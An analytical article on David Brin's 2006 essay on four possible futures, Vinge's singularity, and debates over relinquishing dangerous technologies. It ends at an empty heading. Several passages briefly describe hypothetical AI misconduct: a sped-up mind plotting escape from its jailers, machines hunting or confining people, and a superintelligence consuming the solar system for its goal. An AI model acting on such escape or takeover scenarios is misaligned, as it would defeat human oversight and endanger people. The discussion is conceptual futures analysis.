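# David Brin's "Singularities and Nightmares": four possible futures and the case for openness

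## The 2006 essay and the dangers it starts from

"Singularities and Nightmares" is a March 2006 essay about the future of human civilization by the American physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin. Brin starts from the possibility that technology will soon give a great many people very great power to do good or harm. He sorts what might follow into four outcomes (self-destruction, a positive singularity, a negative singularity, and a retreat into tradition) and asks how a society might avoid the bad ones. In this literature, a singularity is a point at which technology, especially greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world faster than people can foresee.

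Brin studied astrophysics at Caltech and earned a doctorate in physics at the University of California, San Diego. His novels include *The Postman*, *Earth* and *Existence*, and his non-fiction book *The Transparent Society* is about privacy and secrecy. According to his website, *David Brin's speculations about the future*, he advises companies and government defense and security agencies on scientific and social trends.

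### A task force on molecular manufacturing

The essay grew out of a worry about molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable nanoscale machines. The machines would position reactive molecules so that they bond where the design requires. A desktop box containing enough of these machines, called a "nanofactory", could in principle build almost anything, including another nanofactory. Much of the excitement and much of the fear come from this ability to self-copy. If every nanofactory copied itself once a day, one would become about a billion (2 to the power of 30) in thirty days.

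The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a non-profit research and advocacy group, formed a Global Task Force in August 2005 to study what such machines would do to society. The task force's long-term aim was to recommend how to use them safely and responsibly. CRN announced the first results on 27 March 2006 in a press release, *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006). Mike Treder, CRN's executive director, said the group first wanted to establish which risks are real, how they relate to one another, and what people most need to know to cope with them. CRN expected the same factories to make better and cheaper goods of nearly every kind, but also far more powerful weapons and surveillance tools.

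Eleven essays appeared together in *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, a peer-reviewed journal of the Collegium Basilea in Basel. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote on dangers and defenses, Robert Freitas on whether molecular manufacturing is too dangerous to allow, Tom Cowper on policing, and J. Storrs Hall on whether artificial intelligence was close to taking off. Brin's essay, subtitled "The Range of Our Futures", was listed last and had the widest scope. The essays were informed speculation by invited experts, several of them long-standing enthusiasts for the technology, and none reported an experiment.

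CRN planned to post the essays on the websites KurzweilAI.net and Wise-Nano.org, and released all but Freitas's under a license that lets anyone reprint them. Brin's essay has since appeared with more than one subtitle. Brin's site and the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, host it with the subtitle "Extremes of Optimism and Pessimism About the Human Future". That wording dates back to at least March 2009, when it appeared in a blog post, *Singularity visions* (2009). Brin (2017), *Singularities and Nightmares*, a reprint in the paperback anthology *Cities of Empowerment*, has a third subtitle, "The Range of Our Possible Futures".

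### What Vinge meant by a singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and fellow science-fiction novelist, gave the word "singularity" in Brin's title its present sense. He set out the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He called this event the Singularity, a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four ways it might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might also become superhumanly intelligent by linking themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

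Vinge expected a sudden change because of the speed of trial and error. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work. People can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran them faster still would speed up every kind of progress, including the making of better minds, and each round would take less time than the one before. Vinge took the core of this argument from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines.

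The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" in the 1950s, apparently with ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge thought this left out the essential element, superhuman minds. Without them, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Vinge's distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind helps explain why prediction would fail at that point. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. Speed alone would make it hard to confine, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has what feels like years to plan an escape. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of experience, would arrive at any human insight, and he suspected that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the fast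 kind. If he was right, people trying to picture the world after a singularity are in something like the dog's position.

Vinge wrote that if his forecast failed, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". But he held that if a singularity can happen, it will. According to *Singularity visions*, Brin thinks humanity is probably on the way to one but does not regard it as inevitable, and he remarked in an email that his "singularity friends think I am an awful grouch".

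### Small laboratories and many hands

The dangers Brin opens the essay with don't require a superhuman mind, so a reader who doubts that machines will ever outthink people can still take them seriously. They are much closer to Vinge's glut of technical riches.

Brin asks what would happen if biologists and chemists shrank their laboratories as engineers had shrunk computers. Computers once filled buildings, but by 2006 an ordinary mobile phone had as much computing power as NASA had owned during the Moon landings. Biology had begun to change in the same way, since the Human Genome Project had automated much of DNA sequencing and sharply reduced its price. Brin imagines a complete biochemical laboratory, then the size of a house, reduced to a cheap desktop machine he calls the "MolecuMac".

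Such a machine would be a blessing in medicine, because a skilled clinician could quickly adjust a drug or therapy to suit the patient. But computers also produced hackers, and Brin expects a biochemical equivalent, with young people all over the world able to analyze and make any organic compound they like. He guesses that, as with software, 99 percent of what they made would be harmless or very good.

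The danger comes from the remaining one percent. If people with desktop laboratories made a million products, that one percent would be ten thousand, and if even one of those were a contagious disease, everybody else's good behavior would not cancel the harm. The risk grows as equipment gets cheaper, because more people have it, and as it gets better, because each of them can do more damage. A capacity once limited to states and large institutions thus reaches small groups and then individuals. Brin adds that terrorist groups, dictatorships and rogue corporations would have the same tools.

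The remaining possibilities in his opening concern nanotechnology:

- factories that create wealth with extraordinary efficiency
- tiny maintenance machines that enter the bloodstream to cure disease or tune the body
- the breakdown and recycling of stubborn pollutants
- desktop fabricators that turn almost any raw material into almost any product
- runaway self-copying machines that consume everything in reach, the "gray goo" of popular fiction

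Behind the whole list is an old complaint, which Brin regards as close to universal, that wisdom has not kept pace with technology.

Brin makes the point about spreading knowledge more bluntly in *Probing the Near Future*, where he pictures a world of ten billion people, many of them poor and angry, who can instantly call up anything from atom-bomb designs to complete maps of the human genome. He also jokes there that if science keeps growing as it did in the twentieth century, everyone on Earth will be a postdoctoral research fellow by 2070. The joke is a useful warning about his own method, since the MolecuMac also comes from extending a trend.

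The comparison with computers is imperfect. Chips became cheap because engineers could keep making transistors smaller, and a program runs the same way for everyone who copies it. By contrast, chemistry and biology require physical ingredients, purification, and considerable skill that people learn only in the lab. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighborhood in 1993 it killed nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. In 2002, however, Eckard Wimmer's group in New York announced that it had built infectious poliovirus from a published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. That genome is only about 7,500 chemical letters, or "bases", long, and the builders were professional virologists. These cases suggest that equipment and information spread faster than competence. Brin's premise still holds, but the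 danger will probably arrive later and more unevenly than the history of computers would suggest.

### The forecasts twenty years later

In 2006, Brin wrote of changes that might come within "twenty or so years", or by about 2026. He offered them as possibilities, so he is not proved wrong if any one of them has not happened. Comparing them with what has happened can still show whether he anticipated the right kinds of change.

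Brin's most exact forecast was that people would soon be able to have their genomes read while they waited, for about the price of an electrocardiogram. He was right about the price. Reading one human genome cost millions of dollars in 2006, and in 2022 the American company Ultima Genomics announced a method that would do it for $100. Reading a person's genome while they wait has not become routine.

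Parts of the desktop laboratory exist. Amateur biologists appeared well within Brin's period. In *Life Hackers*, Ledford (2010) described Meredith Patterson, a San Francisco programmer who engineered bacteria to make yogurt that glows in the dark, and groups building cheaper versions of standard instruments for use outside the laboratory. HASILVERSTEIN's *The Desktop Gene Machine* later reported on a desktop device from a University of Pennsylvania team that does genetic engineering without manual work.

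Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that write DNA. The French company DNA Script released one in 2021 that made 96 strands at a time, each up to 60 bases long, and later versions print longer strands. Sixty bases is enough for many routine laboratory jobs but is less than a hundredth of the poliovirus genome. To make a working gene or virus from such strands, someone must still join them, check them for errors and put the result into living cells. Other instruments automate some of the joining, but they are expensive professional equipment.

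DNA is also only one kind of molecule, and Brin had all organic compounds in mind. Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow came closest to a machine that could make them. In work published in 2019, its programmable chemistry robot made three known drugs, including sildenafil (Viagra). The robot is a research installation that depends on trained chemists. Teenagers cannot yet make whatever organic compound they choose at home, which is the scenario that gives Brin's opening its force.

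Molecular manufacturing, the technology for which CRN convened the task force, has made the least progress of the three on the list. In the 2006 announcement, *New nanotechnology analysis*, CRN's research director Chris Phoenix described progress toward the technical requirements for desktop molecular manufacturing as "advancing rapidly". Twenty years later there is no nanofactory or universal fabricator, and so no gray goo. Researchers can move single atoms with a microscope tip and fold DNA into tiny shapes, and the mRNA vaccines of 2020 entered human cells inside nanoscale droplets of fat, but none of these is a programmable machine that builds products to order.

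Artificial intelligence has progressed the most, although Brin's opening pages give it little more than a joke, in which he hopes robots will serve hamburgers so that resentful adolescents with home synthesizers need not handle his food. In 2006 no program could discuss an arbitrary subject competently. By late 2026 programs write working software, do original mathematics, and complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also help build their successors, which is the first step in the loop that Good and Vinge described. Vinge's forecast remains open until 2030, and it looks much stronger now than it did when Brin wrote. Capable programs may also affect the laboratory forecast. If a lack of bench skill is holding amateurs back, a patient and knowledgeable tutor would help them even with the same equipment. Brin still writes about AI, and in *The future is not determined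 by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) calls people who foresee vast, unsympathetic cyber-minds "glowering doomers".

The essay's broadest claims are hard to score. Brin gave no way to count harmless and harmful inventions, and nobody has measured the proportion, so his 99 percent figure is a guess. The fear that innovation will outrun people's ability to cope is also hard to check, because he named no event that would show whether it had happened.

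## The four outcomes and how they are told apart

Brin groups the possible results of cheap laboratories and self-copying machines into four outcomes and describes each with examples rather than a strict definition.

Self-destruction covers mass death, ecological suicide and the collapse of society. Any successors would be few and would envy the present. Brin recommends *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond's book about past societies that wrecked their environments, but points out that ecological failure is only one of many ways to fail. Brin thinks a catastrophe could come from rulers' mistakes, as people tend to imagine, but could also happen if the means of destruction reached everybody, including the angriest, before society had grown wiser.

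A positive singularity is a spectacular advance that ordinary people can take part in. They could improve themselves dramatically if they wanted to, but nobody would force them, and the result would not betray the basic decency people value today. Brin also includes a lesser change, a "phase shift" to a higher and more knowledgeable society. He expects such a society to have problems nobody can yet imagine, so it would not be a utopia.

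In a negative singularity, technology advances just as rapidly, but in ways that people alive today would find unpalatable. Brin's violent examples come from the films *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, in which intelligent machines hunt people or keep them captive. But people could also be safe, fed and healthy in a negative singularity. In Brin's much milder example, superior beings harm no one, but they patronize people and go on to great things that people will never understand. Brin remarks that even this version is loathsome to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 had urged scientists to give up certain lines of research.

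Retreat means a return to a more traditional society, in which a ruling hierarchy suppresses the technologies that might lead to any of the other three outcomes. Such hierarchies kept societies much the same for at least four thousand years, so Brin thinks they could probably do it again, at least for a while. The blog post *Singularity visions* calls retreat "neo-Luddism", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. *Brin#2 Thoughts on the Singularity* (Brin, 2009) repeats the four names without that label. The term suggests ordinary people's hostility to machines, whereas Brin is mainly concerned with who holds power.

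### From three outcomes to four

Brin had published a shorter list in 1998, eight years before the essay, when the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's idea of the singularity. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later presented many of those comments as a book chapter. Brin named three options: some form of singularity, or at least the phase shift to a more knowledgeable society; self-destruction; and retreat into a traditional society that discourages the kind of exploration that might lead to the other two. He thought a singularity very likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that sanity and wisdom would have to grow quickly too, or everyone was doomed. This argument gives a good reason to hope for a singularity, but no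 evidence that one will come.

Vinge replied to each option. He found self-destruction quite plausible, and feared that the calm of the 1990s was only a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became widely available. He added that species that evolve intelligence may tend to destroy themselves, which he thought would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations better than the singularity would.

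Retreat reminded Vinge of the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress was nearing its natural end. Vinge expected such a world to have its ups and downs, including fallen civilizations. The comparison with Stent is loose, because in Brin's retreat somebody suppresses new technology, whereas Stent thought progress would stop by itself as the big discoveries ran out and prosperous people lost the urge to strive.

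Vinge said he used "singularity" in a limited sense, to mean the creation of superhuman intelligence through technology. Unfortunately, he added, this did not rule out side effects such as the destruction of humanity. He thus separated the event from the happy result that Brin's 1998 option had attached to it. In his reply to another commentator, he described how the event might go wrong. Two states, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind will win outright, spy on each other and race until, in the final hours, both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this might cause extinction.

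By 2006 Brin had divided the singularity into a positive and a negative kind. This addresses Vinge's point, but it is unknown whether Vinge's reply prompted the division. Brin had already raised the issue in his 1998 comment, where he wrote that there was plenty of room to argue about which type of singularity would be desirable. He also asked whether people could design their artificial successors to think of themselves as human, or whether humans would "simply become obsolete".

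### Two sorting questions

Brin's examples suggest that the four outcomes differ in whether transformative progress happens and whether people fare well. He never states these criteria or gives any other rule for classifying a future.

| | People fare well | People fare badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformative progress happens** | Positive singularity | Negative singularity |
| **It does not happen** | Retreat (a poor fit) | Self-destruction |

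Brin's distinction between positive and negative singularities works, because both involve the same rapid technological advance and differ in how it affects people. But he judges those effects by what people alive today would find acceptable. A medieval monk shown a modern city might be appalled by its godlessness and overlook that most of its children survive. People today could misjudge their descendants' world in the same way, and Brin's standard would then classify a world its own inhabitants love as a negative singularity.

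The bottom row works less well because Brin does not think people fare well in a retreat, which he associates with rigid hierarchies that hold nearly everyone down. In his examples, retreat differs from self-destruction because an organized society survives. The question about welfare therefore means something different in each row, and the table has no place for stagnation that people enjoy, such as Stent's golden age.

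Brin calls the negative singularity a version of self-destruction, which makes sense if people build the machines that ruin them. A machine that exterminates humanity therefore counts as both outcomes.

### Four test cases

An engineered pandemic can't be classified without knowing what happens afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes a possible "doomsday virus" that would spread unnoticed for a long time before killing most of the people it infected. He cites Australian researchers who altered a mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for pest mice. The altered virus killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A human equivalent that brought down civilization would be self-destruction, even if only one person had released it, because Brin has such individuals in mind. But a pandemic could also kill a tenth of humanity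 and leave governments, universities and factories standing. That would be horrific, but it would not be any of the four outcomes. Frightened survivors might then vote for a retreat, or they might build much better medicine and carry on.

Slow, regulated progress is harder to place. Suppose technology advances steadily for a century, regulators test each dangerous invention before releasing it, and most people's lives improve. Nobody has suppressed inquiry, so this is not a retreat, and nobody has lost control. It might count as a positive singularity under Brin's phrase about a phase shift, provided that society ended up wiser as well as richer. But "singularity" would then cover much of ordinary history and would no longer mean a change that outruns people's foresight. Vinge hoped for a related case, a "soft takeoff", in which superhuman intelligence still arrives, but slowly. He thought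 this would be much safer than the very fast transition he expected.

None of Brin's four outcomes matches "Prevail", a scenario in the journalist Joel Garreau's *Radical Evolution* (2005) in which people muddle through by cooperating in unexpected ways. Brin may have noticed this gap himself, since he recommends the book, which also describes a "Heaven" and a "Hell", right after setting out his four outcomes.

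How to classify a future with benevolent machine guardians depends on what the guardians allow. If they help people improve themselves and join in the great projects of the age, Brin would call the result a positive singularity. If they keep people comfortable while pursuing projects that people cannot understand, the result is the mild form of a negative singularity. Vinge mentioned a version of this from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which ordinary humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition rules everywhere else. Guardians might also forbid people to change. In 1998, while writing a sequel to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, Brin described its cautious robots as working for thousands of years to prevent a human singularity, for fear that it would hurt people. A society under such robots would look like a retreat, but superhuman machines would be running it, so transformative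 progress would have happened only for the machines.

The remaining case, a permanent tyranny with advanced technology, could count as a retreat if its rulers freeze invention, or as a negative singularity if they keep inventing. In 1998, though, Brin argued that no such society could last.

### Could a high-technology tyranny last?

Brin wrote in his comment on Vinge that the future would not resemble *Blade Runner* or similar dystopias, because worlds "where massive technology is unmatched by improved accountability" could not sustain themselves. If he is right, a list of long-run outcomes can leave out such worlds.

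Brin's evidence is historical. On his website, he compares oligarchy to a pyramid scheme and says that it governed badly in nearly every past civilization, stifling creativity and leading societies into delusion and ruin. His explanation is that rulers who silence their critics do not hear about their own mistakes. High technology makes mistakes more damaging, so on this view a high-technology tyranny should eventually make a fatal one and destroy itself.

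Bostrom thinks it might be permanent. He imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that dominates the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect its government from insurrection. He classifies such a regime by when it takes over. If it stops technology before humanity has developed much further, he calls the result a "crunch", in which human life goes on but its potential is permanently thwarted. If a small group controls the first superintelligence and uses it to impose narrow values on a highly advanced civilization, he calls the result a "shriek".

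The failure rate of past tyrannies is weaker evidence for Brin's argument than it seems. Those tyrannies fell to foreign armies, rebels, quarrels over the succession, and soldiers who would not fire on a crowd. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Good enough surveillance could find rebels early, and machines could replace the soldiers. The government would still make bad decisions, but it could survive many of them if nobody could remove it. It might also get honest advice from machines, and so not need to tolerate subjects who speak honestly.

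If hierarchies kept societies static for four thousand years, as Brin's account of retreat says, then hierarchy is a very durable form of government. Each dynasty eventually fell, but peasants gained little when one king replaced another. Brin can answer that societies with bows and ploughs could survive their rulers' blunders, whereas a society with engineered viruses could not. This is his best argument, but a prudent tyrant could ban the viruses and keep the surveillance cameras. The result would be the stable tyranny that Bostrom fears, with very advanced policing and little change in most other respects. Brin has given no strong reason to think it impossible. In his scheme it would be a form of retreat, but one that need not be temporary.

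### Other lists of possible futures

Brin's four outcomes do not cover everything that could happen to civilization, because "self-destruction" leaves out disasters that nobody causes. Brin is aware of these, and in Salon's *How will the world end?* (2012) he went through asteroid impacts, bursts of radiation from space, and the supervolcano under Yellowstone. The omission does little harm in an essay about technology.

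A more serious gap is the possibility that progress simply slows down. In 1998, Vinge imagined someone in 2050 explaining why no thinking machine had ever appeared. The explanation was a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which held that the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would add the same amount of usefulness, so a millionfold increase would add only six times that amount. Engineers would keep attempting huge systems, which would keep collapsing. In this future nobody suppresses technology, and people need not be miserable.

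Vinge did not believe the law, but he suggested a way to watch for it. He would bet on stagnation if programming remained a matter of exact engineering, and on the singularity if the most powerful systems came to look more like animals than machines. Developers train today's leading AI systems on data instead of specifying them line by line, which favors his second bet.

Vernor Vinge returned to the subject in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, with three scenarios. In "A Return to MADness", named for the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, states fall back into nuclear confrontation and ruin themselves. In "The Golden Age", technology levels off and humanity prospers for a long time. In "The Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly falls and recovers.

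Bostrom has made two lists of his own. *Existential Risks* covers only disasters that destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Besides crunches and shrieks, it includes "bangs", which are sudden extinctions, and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilization gradually loses the things people value. His later paper, *The Future of Humanity*, sorts the long-run possibilities into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He defines a posthuman condition as a very large change in human life, such as an average lifespan of more than five hundred years. In the same paper, he concedes that technology forecasts are notoriously unreliable, but he rejects a proposal by Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, from a paper on nanotechnology, that people can prepare for the future without predicting it.

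The lists line up only roughly:

| Brin, 2006 | Bostrom's disasters | *The Future of Humanity* | Vinge, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | Bangs, some crunches | Extinction, recurrent collapse | A Return to MADness, The Wheel of Time |
| Positive singularity | None | Posthumanity | None |
| Negative singularity | Some bangs, shrieks, whimpers | Extinction or posthumanity | None |
| Retreat | Some crunches | Plateau | None |
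| No clear place | Natural disasters, technical arrest | Plateau without suppression | The Golden Age |

The main distinction missing from Brin's four outcomes is between permanent and temporary catastrophes. He puts both extinction and a collapse from which people might recover under self-destruction, although they call for different precautions. A society worried about collapse would store seeds and manuals, for example, which are useless against extinction. Bostrom points out that survivors of a collapse might never rebuild, because their ancestors had already burned the coal and oil that were easy to reach, but he also notes that good records of lost technology could make recovery easier.

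Retreat may also be only temporary. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom argues that the longer the timescale, the less likely humanity is to remain anywhere between extinction and a posthuman condition, because every century brings new chances to leave that range. Brin similarly admits that hierarchies could hold technology back only "for a while." If a retreat ends, the other three outcomes become possible again.

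Bostrom is also more careful about surprises. He gives each group of disasters an entry for something unforeseen, since it would be foolish to be confident that anyone has already thought of all the important risks. He also takes the violent machines less literally. He considers a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human intelligence, more or less the plot of *The Terminator*, extremely improbable. He worries more about a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal. If told to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

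Finally, the three lists reflect different views of progress. Bostrom measures a disaster by the potential it destroys, so a peaceful farming society that lasted a million years could count as a crunch. For Vinge, a golden age without superhuman minds is a pleasant prospect. Brin judges futures by what people today could accept, so he has good reason to separate a positive singularity from a negative one. The word "posthumanity" covers both a paradise and a world that one selfish mind has arranged to suit itself.

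Brin is also the only one of the three to treat political suppression as a separate outcome. "Plateau" can describe either a society whose engineers have run out of ideas or one whose police arrest them. Brin's "retreat" describes only the second, where citizens could have voted against the suppression.

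## The case against giving up dangerous technologies

A society could bring about Brin's fourth outcome, retreat, through a policy of renunciation, or giving up research or technologies it considers too dangerous. Bill Joy, the policy's best-known advocate, calls it relinquishment. His argument starts from much the same fear as Brin's essay.

### Joy's argument for relinquishment

The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials, protected information or large facilities, so usually only governments could make them. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would remove this barrier because knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also warned that engineered germs and machines, unlike bombs, could copy themselves,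 so one person's malice or one laboratory's accident could reach the whole world.

Joy considered two ways of living with such technologies. People could spread into space, but most would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Or engineers could build shields, such as the "immune system" of defensive nanomachines that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed. Joy objected that such a shield might attack the living world, as a human immune system can attack the body. The remaining option was relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

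Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He argued that these weapons are hard to create but easy to copy, so American research would eventually have armed terrorists and hostile states. The same reasoning gives a country a selfish motive not to develop any weapon that is hard to invent but easy to reproduce. To check compliance, Joy wanted verification both online and in physical laboratories. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations. He admitted that these measures would reduce privacy and expose trade secrets, and that people would resist them.

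The stakes also strengthen Joy's case. Delaying a cure by thirty years would be a tragedy for the people who needed it, but extinction is permanent, so even a small chance of it might justify a long delay. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. That figure is a guess, and Joy himself made at least one poor forecast, that a breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely by about 2020.

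In *The Odd Way We Design Our Destiny*, Brin compares Joy and other pessimists' dread of superior machines to what *Homo erectus* may have felt on first seeing a modern human. But Joy's argument about germs and self-copying machines doesn't depend on machines outthinking people. Brin cannot easily dismiss it, because the desktop laboratories in his own essay pose the same danger.

Brin has also counted the political scientist Francis Fukuyama among the advocates of renunciation. *Preparing for our Posthuman Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 Lifeboat Foundation piece, describes Fukuyama's book *Our Posthuman Future* as urging it. The label is loose, because Fukuyama wanted to ban reproductive cloning but wanted most of biotechnology overseen by regulators who could tell good uses from bad.

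### Brin's reply, step by step

Put into numbered steps, with the gaps filled in, Brin's reply runs as follows:

1. If a technology is cheap and many people can use it, a ban works only if some authority enforces it everywhere and for good.
2. The societies that held innovation back for long periods were rigid hierarchies, as in Brin's account of retreat.
3. Researchers who resent a ban will carry on in secret. Brin makes this point about AI in Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an extract from his 2026 book, where he writes that nothing is likelier to drive talent into secret laboratories than a coerced suspension.
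4. Everybody else loses the benefits, such as the tailored medicines that the 2006 essay expects from desktop laboratories.

Renunciation would therefore cost people much of their freedom and progress, and the danger would remain, in the hands of people nobody is watching.

The argument that a ban would need a worldwide police force holds for the desktop laboratory, which anyone could hide in a bedroom. It is much weaker for a technology that depends on something scarce and hard to hide. Nuclear weapons, for example, require enriched uranium or plutonium, and only nine states have such weapons, although many more could afford them. Joy, however, chose three technologies that he thought had no such requirement.

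Brin's link between bans and hierarchy is too strong as a general rule. Many democracies forbid reproductive cloning, and nearly every country has joined the treaty against chemical weapons, without becoming feudal. But those bans are narrow, while Joy wanted to limit knowledge across three broad fields with great commercial value. Inspectors would have to look into companies, universities and perhaps homes. Brin's worry grows with the breadth of the ban, and it is serious for one as broad as Joy's.

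The best evidence that banned research would go into hiding comes from the treaty Joy used as a model, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons program in history, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. The treaty has never had an inspection system. Negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001, a year after Joy proposed verification like that for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale. The Soviet case shows that a state can cheat on a ban nobody checks. But the Soviet Union had worked on such weapons since the 1920s, so the treaty did not create the program, and the case does not show that the ban made the world more dangerous than an open race would have.

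Brin's own example is weaker. He recalls the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who helped China build its missiles after the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s drove him out of the United States. But the United States had not suspended rocket research. Officials took away Qian's security clearance, held him in the country for five years and then let him go. His case is a warning against persecuting scientists, but it offers little evidence of how they would respond to a moratorium that also bound their colleagues.

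Giving up dangerous technologies would mean losing real benefits. For example, a broad halt to genetic engineering in 2000 would probably have prevented the mRNA vaccines of 2020. How much weight these losses deserve depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and Brin gives no estimate. A permanent ban would be worse than a delay, which people can recover from, because it would also take away tools they might need against natural disasters and new diseases.

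### What Kurzweil and Freitas would ban

Two other contributors to the 2006 journal issue answered Joy more directly. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006) argues that attempts to block the research will fail and will mainly slow the responsible groups that would have built defenses, so dangerous machines would arrive with nothing to stop them. He concedes that a completely effective ban might work in theory, but does not think anyone could block every group forever.

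Freitas quotes a historical warning from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and Reynolds says that as a result, German missiles bombarded London instead of the other way round. This explanation is too simple, because the German army developed the V-2 with enormous state funding, and a law against private experiments did not stop the British government from doing the same.

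Freitas's technical argument is better. To become gray goo, a single tiny device would have to move about, protect itself, carry its own blueprints, break down whatever it found into raw material, and build copies. A nanofactory would need only the building machinery, which would stop working outside the factory, so nobody would create gray goo by accident. Designers could also make replicating machines that depend on outside help. In a "broadcast architecture", the machine gets its instructions from a separate computer instead of carrying a blueprint. In a "vitamin architecture", it needs an ingredient unavailable in nature.

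Somebody could still build the dangerous kind on purpose, so Freitas wants to ban it. In 2000 he called for an immediate international moratorium on machines that forage and replicate on their own, with exemptions for software simulations and for biological work under existing rules. He would regulate everything else according to risk, as governments already do with things that fly. Anyone may own a kite, airliners are subject to many rules, and treaties restrict intercontinental missiles. To deal with cheats, he recommends defenses prepared in advance and more monitoring.

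Kurzweil's essay "Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses" likewise recommends relinquishment "at the right level". His highest priority is to keep defensive technology ahead of destructive technology, and his list of measures includes temporary moratoriums. He had discussed broad relinquishment in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), writing that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress on all these fronts. He thought even that would probably fail, because underground work would favor the destructive uses.

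Both of these critics would relinquish something, and Joy moved towards their position. Freitas quotes him as saying in late 2003 that the technologies would not stop themselves and that people should "give the good guys a head start". They still disagree about whether defense can keep up. Joy thought nanotechnology was much easier to use destructively than constructively. Freitas thought countermeasures were feasible but laborious. Kurzweil took comfort from computer viruses, which defenders have mostly contained. Biological viruses are less reassuring, because a new one can cross the world in weeks and a vaccine takes months at best. Nobody can settle the question for nanomachines, because neither the weapons nor the defenses exist.

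### Why the 1975 moratorium worked

In July 1974 a group of scientists under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread cancer. Researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

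Brin treats the moratorium, which he dates to 1975, as a success. In the Metro Silicon Valley extract, he writes that the resulting procedures served for almost half a century, until a pandemic that some people blame on a failure to follow them. The origin of Covid-19 remains in dispute. He says the moratorium worked because virtually all the major laboratories and their governments agreed to it, at a time when the important players were few, known, open and mature.

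It probably also helped that the pause covered particular experiments and that everyone could see how it would end. Many of the American researchers depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which could withhold them to enforce the binding guidelines it issued in 1976. Hardly anyone was yet profiting from the technique.

Brin thinks AI meets none of these conditions. People who expect trillions in profits, or who hope to become the founding masters of a new world, will not agree to stop. He also believes that a dozen Wall Street trading houses lavishly fund secret AI research, which he considers the most dangerous kind, but he does not name the firms. A Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, did create a leading AI developer, DeepSeek, but DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download.

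Brin has good reason to be pessimistic about voluntary pauses. The best-known petition, signed by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. Brin dates the petition to early 2025, but it appeared in March 2023. The number of developers who would have to agree is closer to the number in 1975 than he allows, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, but these companies lack openness and a willingness to wait for one another.

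Brin's praise for Asilomar also shows that he does not object to every restraint. All four steps of his argument apply fully to a permanent renunciation. A temporary moratorium stops work for a fixed time, or until the participants agree on rules. It requires no lasting hierarchy and gives up few benefits, so the main remaining objection is that people will evade it if others force it on them. Conditional slowing lets work continue but makes the next step depend on a test, an inspection or a short wait. Brin's argument hardly applies here, because few researchers would move to a secret laboratory in the Gobi to avoid a two-month delay.

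### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

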